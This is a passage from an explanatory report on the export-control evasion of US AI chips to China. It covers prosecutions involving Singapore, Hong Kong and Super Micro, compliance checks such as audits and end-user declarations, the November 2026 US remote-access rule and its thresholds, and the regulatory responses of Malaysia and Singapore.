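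The allegation concerns the logistics company's employees and doesn't establish what its owners knew. But a logistics company has no use for thousands of GPUs. If a seller's file lists one as the final recipient, the seller has not identified the end user and should ask who will collect the goods. The logistics company usually has a delivery address, a description of the cargo and the name of whoever paid for the transport. Any of these may contradict what the buyer told the seller.

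In a smaller case, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, the transactions came to about $3.89 million and involved A100, H100 and H200 chips and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the defendants as two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, so the Tom's Hardware headline is wrong to call all four Americans.

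Bitworks, an Alabama hardware distributor founded by Brian Raymond, bought the equipment lawfully and allegedly sold it to Janford Realtor, a Florida company controlled by Hon Ning Ho. Janford then allegedly arranged illegal exports to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia and Thailand. Tom's Hardware describes Hong Kong as a transit point and mentions no buyer there.

A distributor should have wondered why a company called Janford Realtor needed supercomputers. Raymond was best placed to ask, but was allegedly part of the operation, and Tom's Hardware describes Raymond as its leader. The distributors and manufacturers that supplied Bitworks would have seen only an established American hardware dealer. They could have asked Bitworks who its customers were, and an answer naming Janford Realtor would have given them a reason to investigate further.

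The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. A seller that reviews only its largest orders would miss many sales of this size, even though they can add up.

These prosecutions are for smuggling hardware, so they provide little evidence of how often Hong Kong companies rent GPUs or resell rented capacity. Such rentals were generally not an export offence before November 2026, and a Hong Kong company renting servers in Johor was in much the same legal position as ByteDance.

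### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution also involves an alleged false end user, but in this case people inside the server maker allegedly helped with the deception. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice-president of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations without naming Super Micro or the Southeast Asian buyer, which it calls Company-1.

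Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Its executives and the defendants allegedly prepared false documents stating that Company-1 would use them. A logistics company then repacked servers and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China without a US licence in about three weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro said the alleged conduct broke its policies and got around its compliance controls, The Stack reported in *The SVP, the hairdryer and the $2.5 billion*. Prosecutors also describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. The team's documents may have been complete and consistent, because people who knew what it was looking for had allegedly helped write them. Compliance officers therefore have good reason to contact the customer, its landlord and its bank directly rather than through the sales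 department, which has an interest in closing the deal.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the case. They allege that he coordinated shipments of Nvidia GPUs to China and used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They also allege that one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. In *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses the defendants of diverting servers "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers".

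This accusation goes well beyond BIS's reason for putting Megaspeed on the Entity List two weeks earlier, which was only a risk of diversion. The accusation is unproven, Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and the public account does not identify it as Company-1. If another company ordered servers for Megaspeed, they would not have appeared under Megaspeed's name in Super Micro's sales records, so dropping Megaspeed as a direct customer would not have stopped such orders.

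Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are at large.

| Defendants | Reported quantity or value | Role of Singapore or Hong Kong | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Woon, Lim and three Aperia companies | $250 million | Singapore companies bought the servers | Charged; Wei pleaded not guilty |
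| Li and Luxuriate Your Life | $140 million | Singapore company bought the servers | Charged |
| Shi, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 917 servers | Singapore companies acquired them from Aperia | Charged in November 2026 |
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million | Not specified | Pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan | More than $50 million seized in the investigation | Alleged help from employees of a Hong Kong logistics company | Charged by December 2025 |
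| Ho, Raymond and two others | $3.89 million | Alleged shipments through Hong Kong | Charged in November 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Shao | $2.5 billion | Alleged orders for Singapore's Megaspeed | Liaw pleaded not guilty; the others are at large |

### End-user declarations and audits

In an end-user declaration, a buyer tells the seller who will use the goods, where and for what purpose, and usually promises not to pass them on. The seller uses the declaration to decide whether it needs a licence and keeps it in case officials ask for it. Singapore accuses the first three defendants of falsely promising that nobody would receive the servers except "the authorised ultimate consignee of end users", according to charge sheets reported by ThePrint. The ultimate consignee is the company that finally takes delivery.

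A signed declaration makes a dishonest buyer easier to prosecute, as Singapore's case shows, but the declaration can still be false. A supplier therefore has to check it against facts the buyer doesn't control, before shipping and again once the servers should be running.

Before shipping, the supplier can check whether the buyer has the space and power to run the hardware. At the prices per GPU in the Aolani and Megaspeed cases, $2.5 billion would buy between 36,000 and 74,000 GPUs, which would need roughly 70 to 100 megawatts. Company-1 would have needed leases for several large data halls, and a landlord could have confirmed whether it had them. Aperia could not have been the end user of its 917 servers without about 10 megawatts of power and the space to house them, even if its executives signed statements saying it was.

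Luxuriate Your Life should have been easier to question. It had told Super Micro that it would lease out the servers, a business that requires a data hall, engineers and customers. Super Micro could have asked for the lease on the hall, since even a legitimate new neocloud that may not have tenants yet should know where it will install its servers. It could also have asked for letters from prospective tenants and called the company's registered director to check whether Li worked there.

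After delivery, the supplier can send someone to count the machines. Gao and Hawkins, citing a December 2024 report in The Information, write that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had their servers. If Singapore's charges are right, Aperia International had by then been passing servers to Shi's companies for seven months, and an auditor with a list of Aperia's purchases should have found many of the servers missing. None of the published accounts mentions a visit to Aperia. The alleged transactions continued until February 2025, the month of the arrests.

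Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. US prosecutors allege that the defendants had already sent the real servers to China and had set out thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors. Some of the replicas were also used later for a Commerce Department inspection. According to the US Department of Justice, warehouse cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them, which included moving serial-number labels.

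The audit's location was a warning sign. A company that spends $2.5 billion on servers needs to earn money from them, and it earns nothing from thousands kept in a storage room. If the customer explains that its data hall is unfinished, as Megaspeed could have done in 2024, the supplier should ask when the servers will be running and inspect them again after that date.

An auditor also needs to see the servers work, because a serial number on a box or a screen is weak evidence on its own. Labels can be moved between machines, and IntelliNews reports that smugglers have also duplicated serial numbers and altered them in a server's operating system. The auditor can choose machines at random and have them run a demanding computation, which a replica can't do. To check the rest, the auditor can compare the hall's electricity bills with the number of servers delivered.

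Audits also have to keep up with shipments. In spring 2025, servers allegedly went to China at a rate of about $170 million a week, and Super Micro's audit came three months later. A supplier could limit its exposure by splitting a large order into batches and shipping each one only after checking that the previous batch is installed and running. Honest customers might dislike the delay, especially if they are paying interest on a loan, but they would have little trouble passing the check.

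### Selling hardware on and renting it out

Aperia's alleged declarations could have been true even if it had rented every server to a Chinese company, as long as it kept the machines. It would have received and operated them, and before November 2026 US rules did not treat a remote customer as receiving anything. A supplier that asked only who the end user was could therefore get an honest answer from a neocloud without learning anything about the neocloud's customers.

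An audit of installed servers has the same limit, because every chip that Indosat bought for INF Tech could have passed an inspection in Jakarta. But a careful review of tenants can miss a resale. A neocloud might have ten genuine customers, each with a contract and a clean ownership record, and still have sold half its servers to someone else.

| Check | Servers sold on | Capacity rented to an unclear end customer |
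|---|---|---|
| Testing servers and matching serial numbers | Likely to find missing machines | Finds nothing wrong |
| Comparing electricity use with deliveries | Likely to show a large gap | Finds nothing wrong |
| Reviewing tenants' contracts and owners | May miss the sale | Identifies the tenant, but not always the end customer |
| Comparing logins with the tenant list | Shows little about missing machines | May show that someone else is using the servers |
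| Following the payments | May show proceeds from a sale | May show who really pays the rent |

Payment records are useful in both situations because they can help distinguish a sale from a rental. A seller usually receives a server's full price at once or in a few instalments, while rent normally comes in smaller amounts over several years. If Aperia's bank statements showed payments for 917 servers, they would have contradicted its declarations to Dell more directly than a visit to a data hall could. Dell had no right to see those statements unless its contract gave it one. Aperia's bank could see the payments but would not usually know what Aperia had promised Dell.

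A large prepayment could be the price of the servers or several years' rent paid in advance, and an anchor tenant may have good reasons to pay early. The contract should settle which it is by stating who owns the servers at the end of the term and whether the customer can move them. If the customer can take the servers when the lease ends, the supplier needs to check that customer as a possible buyer from the start, because the rental may become an export.

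## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

Before 19 November 2026, a supplier could usually comply with US export law by making sure its chips stayed in Malaysia with the company that bought them. It now also has to ask who will use the chips. The interim final rule that took effect that day requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them.

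The 132-page rule calls AI "SI" throughout, short for super intelligence, because a presidential order made that the government's term.

### How the licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, along with related software and technology.

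BIS decides these applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. On paper, ByteDance has a better chance of renting chips than of buying them for its own office in Singapore, because a purchase would face a presumption of refusal under the policy BIS adopted in January 2026.

BIS put a condition on the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Under the export regulations, changing how an item is used within a foreign country counts as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. If a neocloud in Johor switches a large cluster from a Malaysian bank to ByteDance, it has transferred the chips and needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the neocloud had no part in the original export, so a company that buys used servers takes on the same duty.

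For such later changes, BIS places the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". This wording is awkward for landlords such as Bridge Data Centres, which own the building while the tenant owns the chips and chooses the customers. A landlord probably isn't making the transfer when a neocloud signs a new customer, but it has good reason to require the neocloud to obtain any necessary licence.

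The words "indirectly" and "for" extend the rule to chains of companies. If a neocloud rents to a Singapore reseller with a Singaporean parent, and the reseller rents to a firm in Beijing, the rule still applies because the computing power reaches the Beijing firm. The Kuala Lumpur company in the hard-drive case would raise the same issue, because its directors were Malaysian but the computing was for a Chinese developer. A supplier that knew this could not rely on the name on the contract.

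US export law often exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply here, so an American chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

The requirement applies only if there is an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad. A US company that installs chips in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese firm does none of these, so the rule appears not to cover such rentals.

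### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 15,800. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. Data sheets often list figures twice as high because they assume "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts operations without sparsity, so a provider that used the larger figure would think it had reached the limit with half as many chips.

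A provider can therefore supply up to 757 H100s or 333 B200s without exceeding the threshold. That allows 94 standard eight-GPU servers with H100s, or 41 with B200s. Blackwell chips also come in racks of 72, and a fifth rack would exceed the threshold. At the price reported for Aolani's order, 333 B200s would cost about $23 million.

Most of the rentals that have drawn attention are far larger. The table counts every Blackwell chip as a B200.

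| Rental | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's plan with Aolani | 36,000 B200s | 1,296 million | 108 |
| ByteDance's talks in Indonesia | 7,000 B200s | 252 million | 21 |
| INF Tech from Indosat | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 6.9 |
| ByteDance from Nscale in Norway | 2,000 B200s | 72 million | 6 |
| Hard-drive case, if the chips were H100s | 2,400 | 38 million | 3.2 |
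| Hard-drive case, if the chips were A100s | 2,400 | 11.98 million | Just under 1 |

The rental in the hard-drive case could be above or below the threshold. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so 300 servers with eight A100s each would be just below it, and one more server would exceed it. With the same number of H100s, the total would be more than three times the threshold. A provider has to know the exact chip model to tell whether it needs a licence.

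TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't limit how long a customer can use the chips. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. A customer with 757 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, could do that much computing in about five months without exceeding the threshold. The largest training runs of 2026 need far more computing power.

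Splitting a cluster between sites does not necessarily reduce the total. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a neocloud rents a Chinese company 200 B200s in Johor and another 200 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Each site provides 7.2 million TPP, below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.4 million and the supplier needs a licence. Linking makes no difference for a cluster the size of Aolani's, because half of it would already be 54 times the threshold.

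The rule's wording is inconsistent on whether a provider must add up the computing power used by all its Chinese customers. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" when it describes the basic requirement, but for "companies" when it describes later changes of use and existing services. The difference would matter to a neocloud that rents 100 B200s to each of four unrelated Chinese start-ups, which use 3.6 million TPP each but 14.4 million together. The word "aggregate" doesn't settle the question, because it could refer to adding up chips, customers or both.

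The better reading is that customers' capacity is added together. BIS set the limit for a data centre or a group of linked ones, and a limit on what a site provides would mean little if each new tenant had a separate allowance. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating capacity for Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest, which makes most sense if BIS will count that capacity as a whole. The firm names the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. Until BIS clarifies how to count, a provider that counts each customer separately is taking a legal risk.

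### The exemption for recommender systems

The remote-access requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS explains that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary of the exemption because of TikTok. A provider could rent it B200s to rank videos without a remote-access licence, but would need one if ByteDance used the same chips, above the threshold, to train a language model. A data centre can switch GPUs from one job to the other overnight. A provider may not see what its customers run, so if it relies on the exemption, it mostly has to trust what they say.

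It would help to give exempt work its own cluster and to write the permitted use into the contract. A cluster whose users all work on TikTok's feed is easier to defend than one they share with ByteDance's language-model researchers. Even then, a provider should ask why a recommender needs as much computing power as the customer wants.

The exemption also doesn't remove the other licence requirements. A neocloud in Malaysia that buys chips for TikTok's recommendations still needs a licence to receive them because of their destination.

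### The licence for five countries

BIS considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exporting advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now requires a licence even for a single chip. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies with a US headquarters or a US-headquartered ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. These must be monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without this licence, but Aolani can't. This gives American hyperscalers an advantage over local neoclouds, which may have to wait for a BIS licence even if none of their customers are Chinese.

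Even with the exemption, an American company needs a licence to rent Chinese customers computing capacity above the remote-access threshold. Microsoft, for example, would need one to rent Alibaba 1,000 B200s in Johor, because that many chips is well over the threshold.

Three licence requirements can now apply to the same server:

| Requirement | What triggers it | Minimum quantity | Main exemption |
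|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test | The recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau | None | Limited licence exceptions |
| Remote access | The supplier knows that a data centre will provide computing power to or for such companies | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Commercial recommender systems |
| Five countries | The chips are going to, or changing hands or use within, one of the five countries | None | US-headquartered recipients, with reports |

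The headquarters test does not usually stop a Malaysian-owned neocloud in Malaysia. It still needs a licence to get the chips into the country, and BIS can use the application to ask who the tenants will be. A neocloud in Norway does not have to apply because of its location alone, so its supplier has to work out whether a Chinese company will use more than the threshold.

### What counts as knowledge

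BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence". They must check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns a share of the customer or controls it, even through other companies. This check is broader than the headquarters test. A Singapore company with a Chinese shareholder may well be headquartered in Singapore, but its supplier must investigate the shareholder before concluding that. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) had already advised exporters to trace beneficial owners under the older rules.

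A supplier legally knows a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, even if it is not certain. The authorities can infer this awareness if the supplier consciously disregarded information it had or deliberately avoided learning the facts.

A tenant might have a Singapore address while its engineers log in from Hangzhou and a Chinese company pays the rent. These facts don't prove who the end customer is, since a Singapore firm can employ people in Hangzhou and receive money from a Chinese investor. But a provider that notices the logins and the payments and doesn't ask about them would find it hard to argue later that it didn't know. Telling the sales team not to record who attends meetings would be worse, because the provider would be deliberately avoiding the facts.

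A provider that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies is in a much better position, because it did not have knowledge if nothing contradicted the tenant's answers. The tenant may still have committed an offence. Morrison Foerster notes that what matters is what a party knows at the time of the transaction. If the provider later discovers who the real customer is, it can no longer rely on its earlier ignorance when it adds chips or renews the contract, and it should get legal advice before continuing the service at all.

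Nvidia may sell to a server maker in good faith, unaware that the neocloud that ordered the servers has already signed a contract with ByteDance. Nvidia's ignorance doesn't excuse the neocloud. Nvidia should ask to see the neocloud's contracts with its largest customers, since a neocloud that is borrowing to buy thousands of GPUs usually has a main customer in mind.

None of this affects the licence for the five countries. A supplier that ships an advanced chip to a Malaysian company in Johor needs that licence even if it knows nothing about who will use the chip.

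### Existing services and the 90-day deadline

A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the 90 days as a grace period for pending and ongoing chip sales, but the rule gives it to data centres already providing the service. Morrison Foerster mentions a separate, conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

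The provider must have the licence by the deadline, and an application alone is not enough. The export regulations normally allow up to 90 days for a decision, and time officials spend waiting for more information may not count toward that limit. A provider that applies in January could therefore still lack a licence on 17 February.

Before applying, the provider has to identify every customer with a Chinese parent, including those that rent through resellers, and add up the TPP that each can use. It also has to decide which sites are linked and whether any of the work qualifies for the recommender exemption. A provider close to the threshold could reduce what it supplies to get below it, but one that hosts 36,000 B200s for ByteDance would have to take back more than 99% of them.

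BIS describes the penalty for missing the deadline as "future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could put a neocloud out of business if it expects to replace its chips every few years. The threat means less to a company that has all the hardware it wants and plans to run it until it wears out. But that company would still need lenders, spare parts and software support, and its suppliers might not want to deal with it.

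### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the interim rule

The Biden administration had tried to limit where large clusters could be built. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that BIS wanted to keep the American lead in technology and protect the country from misuse of large clusters and the most advanced AI models.

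Close allies would have faced few limits, and China would have remained barred. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia were in the large middle group. Each country in that group could have received chips totalling about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, and companies with special authorisation could have exceeded that limit. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance alone would have been 1.6 times Malaysia's allowance.

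The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. The White House budget office received a BIS draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had said the plan would withdraw parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined system.

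The November rule finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of a provision that extends US chip controls to certain products made abroad with American technology. Under the Diffusion Rule, Malaysia could have used up its chip allowance even with no Chinese customers. The new rule sets no national limits, but it restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in countries that the Biden administration would have left almost unrestricted, such as Norway and Japan.

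In Congress, Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to address the same problem. The bill would let the president control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, which already covers exports, re-exports and transfers. Lawler told the House that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" controls on shipments, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

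The House passed the bill in January 2026, and the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Senators have been considering other proposals, including congressional review of chip licences for China and a system for tracking where chips are. The bill still matters because a later administration could repeal the interim rule without Congress's approval. The bill could also give BIS a clearer basis for covering chips in the United States.

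The rule came out during a dispute within the government. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Days before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department answer its critics.

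BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The unusual authorship doesn't by itself make the rule invalid, because BIS issued it under its own authority. But BIS officials must interpret and enforce wording that other people drafted. The confusion between "an entity" and "companies" is an early example of the trouble this could cause.

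### Legal authority

BIS told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. Opponents of the rule can argue that Congress never gave BIS the power to control this service. The Remote Access Security Act helps their case, because the House would have had little reason to add remote access to the law if the law already covered it.

BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency has long restricted ordinary goods when the seller knows they will help to build missiles or nuclear weapons, and the new rule restricts chips when the seller knows a Chinese company will use them. The remote-access service itself needs no licence. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule keeps part of the older position but narrows it considerably.

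This answer is convincing for new shipments, because sending a server across a border is clearly an export. It is weaker for a server that has been in Johor for two years, when only the users have changed. BIS can argue that the use has changed, but a court might ask whether Congress meant "transfer" to cover a new rental contract.

A court may not consider the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual requirements for making regulations and from the usual route for challenging them. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Act to put the rule into force without asking for comments first. A neocloud would probably have to wait until BIS penalised it and then raise its objection as a defence, and few would risk their supply of Nvidia chips to do that.

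### Earlier deployments

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. These claims could affect many businesses besides the original seller, because US export law generally forbids anyone to use, service, finance or resell an item they know was supplied in breach of the rules. A landlord or bank that knows an old shipment was unlawful could also be in breach.

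Providers have a good defence for ordinary civilian rentals, because BIS had issued opinions that its regulations didn't cover them. They can also point to the May 2026 guidance, which let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using their chips for the time being. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS never defined "bona fide", so some companies can't be sure that the guidance protects them.

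BIS has a stronger case against deals that broke a rule already in force, such as the headquarters test. If the supposed owner of a cluster was only holding chips for its Chinese customer, the parties can't excuse the original sale by calling the arrangement a rental.

The 90-day provision suggests that BIS doesn't regard every earlier rental as a violation. It gives existing providers time to obtain a licence, and those that miss the deadline risk restrictions on future exports, not penalties for past service. This is somewhat reassuring for a provider with a clear contract and a documented owner, but BIS could still act against older deals.

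### Enforcement and the choice of countries

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the government can enforce the rule, why it chose these five countries and what compliance will cost. The Megaspeed case gives reason to doubt enforcement, since BIS added the company to the Entity List more than two years after first visiting one of its data centres. BIS must now also process applications from non-American buyers in five countries and judge who is using chips around the world.

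The rule makes companies do much of this work. A neocloud applying for a licence must describe its plans before it gets the chips, so BIS no longer has to discover the customer afterwards. Suppliers also have a strong incentive to refuse doubtful buyers. But a company that has lied to a server maker can also lie on a licence application. The application gives investigators a record, but someone still has to check it against the contracts, payments and logins.

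The delay costs honest buyers money. A company that has borrowed $100 million at 10% to prepay for servers owes more than $800,000 in interest for each month it waits. BIS could reduce this cost by deciding quickly on buyers with well-documented customers, if it has enough staff.

The choice of Southeast Asian countries is easier to defend than the choice of Brazil. US prosecutors have alleged smuggling through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand; Indonesia has hosted large clusters for Chinese customers. Brazil appears in none of the cases described here. TikTok's 2025 announcement of a large data centre there may have been a factor, but BIS cites only the general risk of diversion.

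Chinese companies have also rented chips in Norway and sought them in Japan, neither of which is on the list. The remote-access requirement applies there too, so ByteDance can't avoid it by moving from Johor to Norway. In the five listed countries, the extra licence adds a check on buyers whose customers are unknown or whose chips might be moved. If buyers go to the Philippines instead, where Aolani already plans to expand, the commerce secretary can add the country to the list, though probably only after the chips have started to arrive.

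In the rule, BIS also warns that the United States will consider import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion. These measures could persuade a government to share its records, but they would also affect companies that have nothing to do with AI chips.

### The push towards Chinese chips

Nvidia has argued that shutting American suppliers out of Asian markets would give those markets to foreign competitors. A Chinese company that can't rent B200s in Malaysia has more reason to buy chips from Huawei, which then gains revenue and experience. Once the customer has adapted its software to Huawei's chips, it may not return to Nvidia's.

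Chinese chips are a poor substitute in the short term. Tencent's president warned investors of slower progress, which suggests that the company could not order enough domestic chips. China's total AI computing power is also small compared with that of the United States. The United States had also begun licensing H200s for China, so Chinese developers still had a reason to write software for Nvidia hardware.

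The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were intended for AI data centres unless the factory or packaging company could show otherwise. It has now removed some of the ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This limits one source of replacements but does not cover chips that Chinese factories can make themselves. The rule is likely to bring those factories more orders, which could help them close the gap over several years.

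## How Malaysia, Singapore and the lenders responded

Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose who uses their computing power, and the reported terms of Singapore's new data-centre licences don't either. Both countries control the movement of sensitive goods across their borders, and in 2026 both were preparing new rules for data centres. Since November, banks have asked more searching questions about users than either government has. A neocloud that can't get a US licence may have no chips to rent out, and so no income to repay its loan.

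### Malaysia's permit for moving chips

US pressure on Malaysia at first focused on shipments. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul, then trade minister, said Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune reported. He and the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, formed a task force to tighten the rules for data centres. Malaysia still did not require a licence to import AI chips in November 2026, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

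As part of its tariff talks with the United States, Malaysia began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act for anyone exporting powerful US AI chips or moving them through the country. The trade ministry (MITI) announced the rule on 14 July 2025 in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*.

The legal order behind the announcement, Directive No. 1/2025, is narrower. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, exporters must notify the ministry 30 days ahead only if they know of a link to a "restricted activity" or have good reason to suspect one. A restricted activity is work on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, or dealings with people who do such work. Once notified, the ministry decides whether to require a permit.

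Suppose a company in Johor sold 500 B200s to a Chinese online retailer for a shopping assistant. The sale would need a US licence, and the ministry's announcement suggests it would need a Malaysian permit too. But as the directive is worded, the seller might not even have to notify the ministry, because nobody suspects the retailer of building weapons. Baker McKenzie leaves open how closely the ministry would examine such a sale.

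Exporters can't avoid the duty by not asking questions. In W. Media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* (2025), the law firm Wong & Partners said that exporters should check the end user and the intended use and keep records of what they found. It expected customs officers to look harder at declarations listing China as the destination. A permit application must also include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from, so for American chips Malaysia would rely partly on BIS's decision.

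The directive does not explicitly cover imports or chips already installed in Malaysia, though Wong & Partners thought renting those chips to users abroad might attract regulators' attention. It also does not apply to exports before 14 July 2025, so Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, would generally not have needed a Malaysian permit for any hardware it may have sent abroad before then.

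### Malaysia's advice to data centres and its planned law

The government's public position on Speedmatrix changed several times in November 2026. On 10 November Johari Abdul Ghani, the current trade minister, said the company was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he said that if Speedmatrix had bought GPUs for its own data centres, he could not see what law he could use to investigate it, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports. Malaysian law did not in fact prohibit importing the chips or renting them out.

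The next day his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. By 18 November Reuters was reporting that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. A deputy minister then promised a wider review of AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). These inquiries are about whether chips left Malaysia, and their published aims do not include finding out who used the chips that stayed.

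Under Malaysia's advice of 24 November, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority was to tell every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies that BIS had just put on the Entity List (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). The advice went further than the US listing, which restricts the supply of US-controlled items but does not by itself forbid a landlord to rent them floor space. The ministry threatened action against anyone who broke the law, but Tan mentions no penalty for ignoring the advice. A landlord can follow it by checking its tenants against the seven names, but this would not show who its other tenants' customers are.

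Johari also said that Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres, including their use of powerful chips. Companies planning a data centre would be expected to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they would bring in. Officials could then compare that number with customs records and electricity use, as outsiders have tried to do for Megaspeed. The reported disclosures do not include tenants or end customers. If they applied only to new projects, they would also not cover the 117 projects that Malaysia has already approved, of which 55 were operating in November.

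A separate Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill is due to go to the cabinet in 2027. It mainly covers energy, water and benefits to the local economy, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). The government has not said whether chip monitoring would go in this bill or another one.

### Singapore's export law and data-centre licences

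Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires a permit to export or tranship goods on a control list, and any other goods that the exporter knows or suspects are for weapons of mass destruction. The control list largely follows internationally agreed lists, so a chip that only the United States restricts is not automatically on it.

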